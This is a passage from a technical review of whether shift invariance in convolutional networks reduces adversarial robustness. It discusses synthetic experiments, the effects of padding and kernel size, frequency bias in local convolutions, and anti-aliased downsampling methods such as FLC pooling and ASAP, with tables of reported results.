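in units of one full-strength stripe. Sixteen faint stripes cost a quarter as much as one strong stripe. In the dot task the attacker can use all d positions, which gives the factor 1/√d. Stripes allow less spreading, because faint horizontal stripes in every row would merge into a uniform darkening with no orientation. This may be one reason for the milder loss.

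The pattern was much the same when Benz and colleagues used PGD with an l2 budget of 40, large enough to make the networks mislabel both images. On the transformer, the perturbation consisted of square patches, probably because that network cuts its input into squares. Benz and colleagues call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability vague and ask for further work. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two images and the three networks differ in more than shift invariance. The repeated stripes are still good evidence for the mechanism, because they show that the attack exploits positions where the training images had no stripe.

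### Random vectors and sine waves

Training a shift-invariant network resembles training a fully connected one on every shifted copy of the data. More training data usually improves robustness, so the harm from these copies is puzzling. Singla and colleagues suspected that the copies raise the dimension of the data, the number of independent directions needed to build all its signals. They tested this idea on two artificial data sets with signals of length d = 2,000. Each class in both sets contains n signals at right angles to one another, so its dimension is n.

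In one data set the signals are random vectors, and shifting them greatly raises their dimension. Any signal is a sum of waves, and a shift moves each wave without changing its frequency. Since a random vector contains every frequency, the shifted copies of even one such vector generally span all 2,000 dimensions.

The other data set consists of sine and cosine waves that complete k periods over the length of the signal, with k from 1 to n. Odd values of k form one class and even values the other. Shifting a sine wave by s gives

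sin(2πk(x + s)) = cos(2πks) · sin(2πkx) + sin(2πks) · cos(2πkx)

A shifted wave is a linear combination of the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency. Both are already in the class, so the dimension stays at n however far the signals move.

If a higher dimension reduces robustness, the fully connected network should become less robust on both data sets as n grows. The convolutional network should be much less robust on random vectors than on waves, especially when n is small. The average l2 distances to an adversarial example were as follows.

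| Signals and network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

These predictions hold, but dimension leaves much unexplained. On the waves, the convolutional network's distance is two to three times the other network's, even though shifting does not raise the waves' dimension and the two would be expected to do about equally well. The convolutional network's distance also rises from 0.272 to 0.326 as n goes from 50 to 200, although the dimension quadruples. On random vectors, its distance falls by about a quarter as n increases, even though the shifted copies span 2,000 dimensions at every n.

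A fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, trained by plain gradient descent, has no preferred directions, so the distances should be the same for any two sets of equally long orthogonal signals. At n = 200, however, they are 0.060 and 0.103 for the two data sets. Some other difference, perhaps in the optimiser or the scale of the signals, must be responsible. Comparisons between the two networks on the same data are therefore safer than comparisons across data sets.

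The waves also show that the difference in DC no longer predicts a convolutional network's robustness once the network has learned a non-linear boundary. A wave that completes whole periods sums to zero, so every signal in both classes has a DC component of zero. By Theorem 1, no linear classifier can separate these classes together with their shifts. The same is almost certainly true of the random vectors, because both classes come from the same distribution and there is practically no chance that every signal in one has a higher mean than every signal in the other. Yet at n = 50, the convolutional network's distance is eight times as large on the waves as on the random vectors.

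A convolutional network can separate the waves without using their mean. A filter tuned to one frequency gives an output that swings above and below zero, and ReLU keeps only the positive half. The average over all positions then measures the strength of that frequency, wherever the wave starts. The proof for the dots doesn't apply here because it relied on an image and its negative having opposite labels. The negative of a sine wave is the same wave moved by half a period, so it belongs to the same class.

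Shift invariance does not reduce even the best achievable robustness here. Waves of different frequencies remain orthogonal after any shift. If all signals have norm 1, signals from opposite classes stay √2 apart, and a nearest-neighbour rule over all shifts places each signal √2/2 (about 0.71) from the boundary.

Shift invariance also only slightly reduces the robustness possible for random vectors. With 50 vectors of length 1 in each class, the closest shifted vector of the other class is typically about 1.34 away, compared with 1.41 without shifts. A nearest-neighbour rule could therefore keep each training vector about 0.67 from the boundary, some twenty times as far as the trained convolutional network did. The fully connected network's 0.113 is also far below what is possible. As with the dots, most of the loss in robustness comes from the boundary that training finds.

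### Dimension or margin

Adding shifted copies can reduce the margin as well as raise the dimension. To separate the two effects, Singla and colleagues built a third data set in which all members of a class share a component. Signal i of class j is

x = p·c_j + r_i

where c₁ and c₂ are the shared directions, r_i is a direction that belongs to this signal alone, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Projecting the signals onto (c₁ − c₂)/√2 gives p/√2 for one class and −p/√2 for the other. The margin is therefore at least √2·p, however many signals there are.

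A linear classifier can do better by also using the individual components. Giving every r_i in a class the same weight and choosing the best balance between shared and individual components puts each signal at a distance of

√(p²/2 + 1/(2n))

from the boundary, which is the most that any linear classifier can achieve for all the signals at once. The table compares this with the average distances that Singla and colleagues measured for a fully connected network.

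| | p = 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, measured | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.181 |
| n = 50, best linear | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.173 | 0.235 |
| n = 100, measured | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.181 |
| n = 100, best linear | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.224 |
| n = 200, measured | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 0.170 |
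| n = 200, best linear | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.087 | 0.150 | 0.218 |

The measured distances follow the formula fairly well, though they fall short of it when p is large. Without a shared component, going from 50 to 200 signals per class reduces the measured distance by 43%. At p = 0.3, the same increase in dimension reduces it by only 6%. In the formula, n enters only through the term 1/(2n), which matters little once p²/2 is much larger. Dimension thus seems to matter here mainly because it affects the margin. (The small dip at n = 50 and p = 0.05 is probably noise. With p = 0 the set is essentially a new draw of the random vectors, and that alone changed the result from 0.113 to 0.106.)

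Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by raising the implicit dimension of the data, which shrinks the margin, though they say the question deserves more attention. The experiment supports the link between margin and robustness only for fully connected networks. The researchers did not train a convolutional network on the third data set because they could not control the margin once all shifts were included. The waves are also a counterexample if "margin" means the linear margin, because they have no linear margin over all shifts, yet the convolutional network got its best results on them.

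Later theory that doesn't involve shifts explains why the fully connected network loses robustness as n grows. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow on m nearly orthogonal inputs of equal length. They proved that a single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, changes the label of every training input, and that its length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√m. At this rate, the distance would halve when n quadruples. In the experiment at p = 0, it fell from 0.106 to 0.060.

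Vardi and colleagues also proved that a much more robust network exists for the same data. Each of its hidden units responds to one training input and has a negative bias that keeps it at zero for all the others. For orthogonal inputs, changing the predicted label takes a perturbation of at least about a quarter of the input's length. Training does not find this network because it favours small weights for a given output, and the weights can be smaller without the biases. Without them, every input lies at the threshold of the units that respond to other inputs, so one small perturbation can activate many units of the opposite class at once. In their experiments, widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units barely changed the size of the perturbation.

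Low-dimensional data does not guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) showed that networks trained on data in such a subspace have large gradients perpendicular to it, and that small perturbations in those directions fool them. Plain gradient descent changes each hidden unit's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the weights keep their random initial values in every direction perpendicular to the subspace. Adding shifted copies of the inputs that extend into these directions might even help, so a higher dimension need not always be harmful.

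### Input dimension as a rival explanation

The dimension of the data is different from the input dimension d, the number of values in an image. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argued in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that vulnerability grows with d in nearly the same way for all common architectures. If d alone determined vulnerability, shift invariance would be irrelevant.

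They start from the fact that an attack with a small l-infinity budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, because the attacker can move every pixel in its most harmful direction. For a single unit connected to d pixels, standard initialisation gives the weights a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output at roughly the same scale whatever the number of inputs. The absolute weights then add up to about d × 1/√d = √d, so the increase in loss is proportional to ε√d.

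Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this rate holds at initialisation for deep ReLU networks with fully connected layers, convolutional layers or both, with or without strides. The number of paths from a pixel to the output depends on the architecture, but the scaling of the random weights exactly offsets it. The l2 norm of the output's gradient does not depend on d, so vulnerability grows only if the l2 budget grows with the image, as it does when the attacker may change each pixel by a fixed amount.

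To test whether the rate still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on size, but the sum of absolute gradients grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth and, at high strength, removed it, but also reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

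This account cannot explain the synthetic results. On the dots, the fully connected and convolutional networks received images of the same size, but their distances differed by a factor of about √d. The random vectors and the waves all have 2,000 values, yet the measured distances range from 0.024 to 0.326. Something in training or in the data must produce these differences, and a theorem about random weights covers neither.

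Shift invariance does not explain the results on enlarged images. Copying pixels enlarges the dot along with the background, so in the linear theory the ratio between the distances with and without invariance stays the same. The smallest l-infinity perturbation that fools the invariant linear classifier also stays the same, because it equals the mean pixel value of the dot image. The linear theory therefore predicts that copying pixels adds no vulnerability, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed added vulnerability in trained networks. Both explanations can be right, since theirs concerns the size of the input and shift invariance concerns the difference between architectures at a given size.

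They also complicated the case against shift invariance by proving that average pooling, unlike striding, shrinks the gradient at initialisation. If the pooling layers average over a₁, …, a_n positions without overlap, the gradient's length falls by a factor of √(a₁ × … × a_n). Pooling can also shrink the differences between class scores, so a smaller gradient need not mean a more distant boundary. They therefore attacked trained networks as well. On CIFAR-10, they trained 20 networks each with average pooling, max pooling and strided layers. Clean accuracies were very close, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust, though less so than the theorem suggested. After training, their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation.

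All three kinds of network ended in global average pooling, so they differed only in how they reduced resolution in earlier layers. Averaging neighbouring values before sampling also reduces aliasing, so the most robust networks in this comparison were probably the most shift-invariant too.

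## Experiments that change one design feature on small images

Fully connected networks do poorly on photographs, so their robustness is easier to compare with that of convolutional networks on simpler images. Singla and colleagues used two sets of 28×28 greyscale images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing of Fashion-MNIST. The two kinds of network reached similar clean accuracies on both datasets.

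The fully connected networks had either one hidden layer of 256 to 2,048 units or two or three hidden layers of 256 or 512 units each. Each convolutional network had a single layer of filters with stride 1 and circular padding, then ReLU, global average pooling and a final fully connected layer. This design is exactly invariant to every circular shift. All networks trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training images) with the Adam optimiser, in batches of 200. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell tenfold at the 10th epoch and again at the 15th.

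The fully connected networks learned almost no shift invariance. Their consistency ranged from 16.00% to 20.69%, compared with 10% for random guesses among ten classes and 100% for the convolutional networks, which are shift invariant by construction. Under PGD attacks, the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks on both datasets, with both l2 and l-infinity budgets. The gap was widest at large budgets.

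Singla and colleagues attacked these networks only with PGD, using ten steps of size ε/5 and one random restart, which could distort the comparison. The convolutional networks are certainly fragile, but a stronger attack might lower the scores of the fully connected ones. More steps might not change much in networks this shallow. Masked gradients are a more serious possibility, because the fully connected networks may have been more confident. Masking would matter most at large budgets, where robust accuracy might level off when it should drop to zero. AutoAttack would be a better test.

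Even with a perfect attack, comparing fully connected and convolutional networks would not isolate the effect of shift invariance, because the networks differ in other ways too. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network has 784 weights, one for each pixel, while a 3×3 filter has nine. If the filters are small, global pooling also discards information about how distant parts of the image are arranged, which a fully connected layer can use.

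### Adding shift invariance in steps

A second experiment on MNIST removes most of these differences. Singla and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks that each had 1,000 filters of 28×28 weights, as large as the image, and varied only the amount of circular padding. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is a fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. With padding, the filter can also extend past the edge of the image, which has the same effect as keeping the filter fixed and shifting the image circularly.

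The padding size p counts both edges together, so the filter can take p + 1 positions in each direction. The pooling layer averages over these positions, and the final layer is linear. The whole network therefore computes

f(x) = average of g(xˢ) over (p + 1)² circular shifts s

where xˢ is the image shifted by s and g is a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units. Each step in padding adds more shifted copies to the average.

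| Padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions averaged | 1 | 25 | 81 | 169 | 289 | 441 | 625 | 841 |
| Consistency (%) | 18.06 | 18.08 | 15.13 | 21.67 | 29.83 | 38.40 | 71.45 | 97.80 |

A padding of 27 would cover each of the 784 possible shifts exactly once and make the network fully invariant. With a padding of 28, the last position in each direction repeats the first, so some shifts count more than once. This probably explains why consistency reaches only 97.80%.

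Consistency stays low until the average covers most of the shifts. With a padding of 20, for example, the filter takes 21 of 28 possible positions in each direction. If all shifts are equally likely, an average of (21/28)², or 56%, of the copies that the network averages are the same before and after a random shift. But the predicted label stays the same in only 38% of cases.

As padding and consistency rose, robust accuracy fell under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. This experiment is the closest the 2021 paper comes to a controlled test. All eight networks have the same layers and the same number of filter weights (784,000), and their filters always cover the whole image, so neither parameter count nor filter size can explain the trend.

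The dot images show how averaging can reduce robustness. Suppose that g is linear and responds only to the pixel where the dot lies. After averaging, f gives equal weight to a square of (p + 1)² pixels, and the distance from each image to the boundary is 1/(p + 1). This distance falls from 1 without padding to 1/28 with a padding of 27, which matches the 1/√d distance for the fully invariant linear classifier. A trained network need not behave like this, but the example shows that even a partial loss of location can reduce robustness.

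The number of positions that the network averages changes along with its invariance. The two are hard to separate because the averaging makes the network invariant. The first four networks allow a partial check, because their consistency stays between 15% and 22% while the number of positions rises from 1 to 169. If robustness already falls among these four, it depends on something that consistency does not measure. Singla and colleagues describe only the overall trend. Another control would be a network that averages over the same number of fixed but random rearrangements of the pixels, which would not make it shift-invariant.

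Averaging can also shrink the differences between the raw scores, making a network less confident. PGD would then have a clearer gradient to follow in the networks with more padding, which would exaggerate the trend. The final layer can undo the shrinkage by learning larger weights, so it is uncertain whether the effect occurred here.

MNIST is also a favourable case for the 2021 claim. Its digits are centred, so location is a reliable guide and the task requires no invariance to large shifts. A circular shift of 14 pixels can even split a digit and leave the halves at opposite edges. The experiment is good evidence that shift invariance reduces robustness when the task does not need it, but it does not measure how large the reduction is when objects appear in different places.

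### Padding and kernel size in a ResNet

*On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) varied the padding in a more realistic network, a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The study compared zero padding, circular padding, replicate padding (which repeats the pixel at the edge) and reflect padding (which mirrors the image). It also varied the kernel size (the width of the filters) from 3 to 9 pixels, with enough padding to keep the feature maps the same size.

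For each combination they trained ten networks from different random starting points. They did this once with normal training and once with adversarial training, which used a one-step attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Training | Kernel size | Zero | Circular | Replicate | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 8.52 | 4.69 | 4.90 | 5.79 |
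| Normal | 5 | 17.69 | 10.44 | 11.12 | 12.33 |
| Normal | 7 | 29.06 | 17.86 | 24.55 | 24.35 |
| Normal | 9 | 39.18 | 30.52 | 36.39 | 34.81 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 36.88 | 32.09 | 35.91 | 36.82 |
| Adversarial | 5 | 37.48 | 32.34 | 37.30 | 37.12 |
| Adversarial | 7 | 37.42 | 30.16 | 37.08 | 37.26 |
| Adversarial | 9 | 37.49 | 31.09 | 36.89 | 37.25 |

Gavrikov and Keuper do not state the budgets for these figures, but their other results imply an l-infinity budget of 1/255 for normal training and 8/255 for adversarial training. At the larger budget, every normally trained network scored below random guessing, and most scored nearly zero, so a score of 39.18% must come from the smaller budget. The scores are also just below those for single attacks at these budgets, as expected for a combination of attacks. For zero padding and kernel size 3, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 13.87%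 after normal training and 37.62% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks therefore faced a budget eight times as large, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

Circular padding gave lower robust accuracy than zero padding in all eight rows. Whether this supports the 2021 claim depends on which network is more shift-invariant, and Gavrikov and Keuper did not measure consistency. They write that zero padding increases translation invariance and that circular padding appears to break it. If they are right, the less invariant network was also less robust, which would count against the claim.

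The papers they cite for this remark found the opposite. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, studied federated learning, in which users train a shared network without sending their images to the server. They showed that an image can still be reconstructed from the gradients a user sends. They recovered a fairly good picture when the network used zero padding, but with circular padding the object came out in separate pieces and its location was lost. They attribute this to the network with circular padding being provably translation-invariant, and they call zero padding a privacy risk because it reveals location.

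*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) also traces position information to zero padding. In its experiments, removing this padding from a VGG network made predictions of position from the network's features much less accurate.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) give the clearest test in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. They placed a red block and a green block on black 32×32 images and assigned the class by which block was further left. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other, so a network could also use vertical position to tell the classes apart. The researchers tested the networks on images with the same arrangement and on images with the vertical positions swapped.

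| Padding | Same heights (%) | Swapped heights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero, feature map keeps its size | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full zero padding | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With ordinary zero padding, the network relied almost completely on height. With circular padding it could not use height, and its accuracy was the same on both sets. It was less accurate than the network with full zero padding because wrapping adds misleading content, placing each block both to the left and to the right of the other. Full zero padding avoids this problem and also removes the information about location, because it adds enough zeros for every weight of a filter to pass over every pixel.

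Circular padding gives a network some information about position in ordinary photographs. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared four kinds of padding and found that zero padding gave the most position information, often with circular padding second. This is probably because opposite edges of a photograph seldom match, which creates an abrupt seam where they meet. A circular shift moves the seam with the rest of the picture, so the network's answer stays the same. When a camera moves, the seam stays at the edge of the frame while the object changes place, so a network could learn to use the object's distance from the seam. Circular padding therefore provides invariance to circular shifts, the kind covered by the 2021 theory, but not to every movement of an object.

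The ResNet in these experiments has two strided steps, which reduce the 32-pixel image to feature maps 8 pixels wide. Circular padding therefore makes the network exactly invariant to circular shifts by multiples of four pixels, while zero padding does not. The network is also less robust with circular padding, which agrees with the 2021 claim.

The results for the other kinds of padding make shift invariance a less convincing explanation. With normal training and a kernel size of 3, replicate padding scored 4.90% and reflect padding 5.79%, close to the 4.69% for circular padding, although neither makes a network exactly shift-invariant. Zero padding is the outlier here, and something other than invariance may make it more robust.

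With adversarial training, robust accuracy is 4.8 to 7.3 percentage points lower with circular padding than with zero padding, while the other two padding types are within one point of zero padding. Part of this gap is a general loss of accuracy. At kernel size 3, clean accuracy was also 2.7 points lower with circular padding (69.17%) than with zero padding (71.84%). The misleading content at the edges could cause some or all of the loss. Gavrikov and Keuper did not test full zero padding, which removes location without wrapping the image. Attacks on networks with that padding would help separate the effect of the edge content from the effect of removing location.

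They did remove padding altogether, and the result goes against the claim. In the experiment with coloured blocks, the network without padding relied most on location, so by the 2021 argument it should also be the most robust. But removing the padding from the ResNet with kernel size 3 reduced robust accuracy from 15.23% to 9.80% under AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy loss. Clean accuracy fell from 90.26% to 87.19%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of padding, since the deepest feature maps also shrank from 8×8 to 4×4 values.

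Border handling may change the invariance of trained networks only slightly. When Kayhan and van Gemert trained four ResNets on part of ImageNet, replacing ordinary zero padding with full zero padding raised consistency by 0.95 to 2.5 percentage points.

Kernel size affected robust accuracy much more than the kind of padding did. In normally trained networks with zero padding, robust accuracy rose from 8.52% to 39.18% as kernels grew from 3 to 9 pixels, while clean accuracy fell by only two points. Reduced shift invariance is unlikely to explain this gain, although larger kernels need more padding and the extra zeros could reduce invariance. Robust accuracy also rose, from 4.69% to 30.52%, in the circular networks, which are exactly shift-invariant at every kernel size. Gavrikov and Keuper also suspect that the kernels matter more than the padding.

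Larger kernels have more weights (81 for 9×9, nine for 3×3), so the number of parameters might contribute to the benefit. The benefit is also limited to small perturbations. With adversarial training and the perturbation budget of 8/255, kernel size made almost no difference.

### Weight sharing, small filters and high frequencies

Kernel size also matters in a line of research on what kind of perturbation fools a network. This work separates the effect of small filters from that of weight sharing, partly by using locally connected layers, in which every position has its own small filter.

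Removing weight sharing to reduce shift invariance makes networks less accurate. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin et al., 2021) replaced the convolutional layers of a 20-layer ResNet with locally connected ones, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.2% to 49.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training the locally connected network on 16 shifted versions of each image raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 85.0%.

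Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, separated the two features by adding a fourth design, full-width convolution, which shares weights between positions but has filters as large as the image. They trained networks of all four kinds on CIFAR-10, with and without ReLU, and attacked them. They used the Fourier transform to split each perturbation into frequencies, from low (gradual changes across the image) to high (rapid changes from one pixel to the next).

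Their starting point was a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks, whose layers combine into a single set of weights β with one value per pixel. Many choices of β fit the training data equally well. With fully connected layers, training favours the β with the smallest Euclidean length. With L layers of full-width convolution, it favours the β with the smallest value of

‖β̂‖_(2/L)

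where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. For L = 2 this is the sum of the absolute values of all frequency components. Larger values of L penalise a β with many small components more heavily. Training therefore favours weights made up of few frequencies, especially in deep networks.

The linear networks in the experiment behaved as predicted. With one hidden layer, this sum was 2,232 for the fully connected network and 1,598 for the full-width network, although the Euclidean length of β was almost the same. The theorem does not determine whether the preferred frequencies are high or low.

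Small filters are more likely to respond to high frequencies because, by the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. Only a wide filter can respond to a single frequency and ignore all others. A filter one pixel wide responds equally to all frequencies. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels reduces the highest-frequency pattern, in which bright and dark pixels alternate, to a third of its strength. Averaging a whole row with an even number of pixels removes that pattern completely.

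Caro and colleagues state as a theorem that narrower filters shift the energy of β towards high frequencies in linear convolutional networks. For a single filter, they prove a lower bound on the energy outside the low frequencies, which doesn't show that every narrow filter favours high ones. Their extension to several layers relies on a false inequality, that the share of low frequencies after several filters is at most the product of the filters' separate shares. Averaging over three pixels twice is a counterexample. It reduces the fastest alternation to a ninth of its strength and leaves the constant part unchanged, so the share of low frequencies rises. The experiments are therefore better evidence for a bias towards high frequencies than the theorem is.

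In one experiment, Caro and colleagues hid a faint pattern for each class in a chosen range of frequencies in the training and test images. A network that detects these frequencies can identify the class from the pattern. When the pattern was in the lowest frequencies, all the networks learned it and reached nearly 100% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers when the pattern was in the highest frequencies. Without the pattern, such networks scored about 40%.

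| | Weights shared between positions | Separate weights for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Filters as large as the image | 40.97% (full-width convolution) | 41.21% (fully connected) |
| Small filters | 98.47% (local convolution) | 54.73% (locally connected) |

Small filters alone helped a little, and weight sharing alone did not help. Together they let the network use the pattern almost perfectly.

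Adversarial perturbations followed a similar pattern. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, a later version of the work, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. They used three datasets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers) and two greyscale datasets (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). On the colour datasets, this frequency was higher for local convolution than for full-width convolution or locally connected layers. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of high frequencies in the weights of linear networks fell steadily as the filters grew from 3 to 32 pixels.

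MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were exceptions, which Caro and colleagues attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency detail in these images. Singla and colleagues compared fully connected and convolutional networks on the same two datasets, so the bias towards high frequencies is unlikely to explain their results. It is even less likely to explain the padding experiment, in which all the filters were as large as the image. The bias could help explain why larger kernels made the ResNets on CIFAR-10 more robust, but Gavrikov and Keuper did not report the frequencies of their perturbations.

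Gunasekar's theorem and the experiments built on it concern the effect of convolution itself, whether or not a pooling layer makes the network shift-invariant. The linear network in the theorem ends in a fully connected layer, so its output can change when the image shifts.

The experiments also do not show which design is the most robust. Caro and colleagues used PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, which fooled the fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 every time. Across all 18 networks in the study, the attack's lowest success rate was 99.7%, so differences in robustness could only have appeared at smaller budgets. An l2 budget limits the length of a perturbation regardless of its frequencies, so lower frequencies do not in themselves make an attack harder.

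The average lengths of the perturbations give no clear ranking of the designs. For networks with ReLU, the average lengths, measured on the Fourier transform, were 22.06 with fully connected layers, 22.32 with locally connected layers, 20.57 with full-width convolution and 24.63 with local convolution. Weight sharing went with slightly shorter perturbations with large filters and slightly longer ones with small filters. These figures are weak evidence because an attack with a fixed budget is not designed to find the shortest perturbation that works. The networks also differed in clean accuracy, which was 63% with local convolution and 52% to 54% with the other three designs.

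## Experiments with anti-aliased downsampling

In the padding experiments on CIFAR-10, circular padding, which in theory makes a ResNet more shift-invariant, made it less robust. Reducing aliasing in a network's strided layers also makes it more shift-invariant, and is usually done by removing high frequencies from each feature map before sampling it. In most experiments, anti-aliased networks are about as robust as ordinary ones or somewhat more robust. These results are the main evidence against the claim that shift invariance generally makes classifiers easier to attack.

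### How striding helps an attacker

Take a row of eight pixels that all have the value 100, and a layer with stride 2 that keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh. An attacker adds 4 to each of these pixels and subtracts 4 from each of the others:

104, 96, 104, 96, 104, 96, 104, 96

The altered row still averages 100 and looks evenly grey from a normal distance, but the layer outputs 104, 104, 104, 104, as if the whole row had become brighter. If the altered row shifts by one pixel, the output drops to 96, 96, 96, 96. The pattern that changes the layer's output therefore also makes that output depend on position.

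If the layer blurs its input with the weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 before sampling, a pixel of 104 becomes (96 + 2 × 104 + 96)/4 = 100, and a pixel of 96 becomes (104 + 2 × 96 + 104)/4 = 100. The layer then outputs 100 everywhere, with or without the shift. Here, removing the highest frequency both restores shift invariance and blocks the attack.

Striding also helps an attacker with an l2 budget, who can leave the discarded pixels unchanged. Raising the four surviving values by 4 takes a perturbation of length √(4 × 4²) = 8. With the blur, the shortest perturbation with the same effect raises all eight pixels by 4 and has length √(8 × 4²), or about 11.3. In a two-dimensional image, a stride-2 layer keeps one pixel in four, so the blur doubles the required length.

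An l-infinity budget doesn't limit the number of pixels an attacker can change. The attacker can brighten every pixel by 4, and the blur won't remove the change. Anti-aliasing should therefore help more against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks. It also doesn't protect against the uniform darkening that fooled the shift-invariant network on the white dot. The 2021 theory concerns perturbations that spread over many positions, while anti-aliasing removes perturbations that vary quickly from pixel to pixel, so both effects can be present in one network.

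Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack of this sort by hand against a small system that computes horizontal differences in brightness with a strided filter. Changing each pixel by at most 16/255 left the picture looking the same but completely changed the output. This proves that an attacker can exploit aliasing, but not that PGD does so when it attacks a trained network.

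Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, looked for signs of this in a trained network by attacking it with 100 steps of PGD and tracking the share of frequency components that alias in the intermediate layers. Roughly half of the components aliased even without the attack, and the attack raised that share only slightly. They concluded that aliasing did not seem to be the main weakness. However, their measure counts components regardless of strength, and an attacker can put more energy into components that already alias without raising the count.

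### FrequencyLowCut pooling

A blur with a small filter weakens most high frequencies without removing them. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, designed a downsampling layer, FLC pooling for short, that removes them entirely. It works in four steps:

1. A Fourier transform converts the feature map into an array of the same size, with one entry for each frequency.
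2. The layer rearranges the array so that the low frequencies lie in the centre.
3. It crops the array to the central half in each direction, which discards the frequencies that a map of half the width and height cannot carry.
4. It reverses the rearrangement and applies the inverse Fourier transform, which yields a feature map half as wide and half as high.

The alternating pattern completes four cycles in the row of eight pixels. A row of four pixels can represent at most two, so the crop removes the pattern. The layer has no weights to train or settings to choose. An ordinary convolution would need an infinitely wide filter to do the same.

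FLC pooling prevents aliasing only in the downsampling steps. ReLU cuts a signal off sharply at zero, which creates new high frequencies. Chaman and Dokmanić note that this can undo the invariance that anti-aliasing provides. A network with FLC pooling is therefore more shift-invariant than an ordinary one, but not exactly shift-invariant.

Grabinski and colleagues tested the layer in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Consistency rose from 86.48% to 94.46%. With normal training, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 7.15% to 10.00% for an l-infinity budget of 1/255 and from 6.68% to 11.27% for an l2 budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell from 95.08% to 94.66%.

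Consistency thus rose by eight points with no loss of robustness, contrary to what a general link would predict. The gains in robustness are small, though, and Grabinski and colleagues call them marginal. They conclude that removing aliasing does not make a network robust without adversarial training. The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 94.78% in the consistency test and 95.08% in the attacks, so the two tests probably used separate training runs, and differences between runs could account for part of the gain.

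A later paper suggests that they might. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) trained each network five times. They also refined FLC pooling, which crops frequencies abruptly and so leaves faint ripples beside edges in the feature map. Their method, ASAP, reduces the ripples by fading out the higher frequencies with a Hamming window before the crop. The table gives the average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, of normally trained networks under APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically.

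| Network | Ordinary downsampling | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49 | 74.17 | 75.06 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.36 | 66.30 | 71.24 |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | 68.75 | 65.95 | 67.98 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55 | 77.65 | 78.24 |

FLC pooling raised robust accuracy in two networks and lowered it by about three points in the other two. One of the losses was in Preact-ResNet-18, for which the 2022 paper reported a gain. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.4 to 2.0 points, so it takes several runs to establish differences of this size. ASAP did better than ordinary downsampling in three of the four networks. The researchers did not measure consistency.

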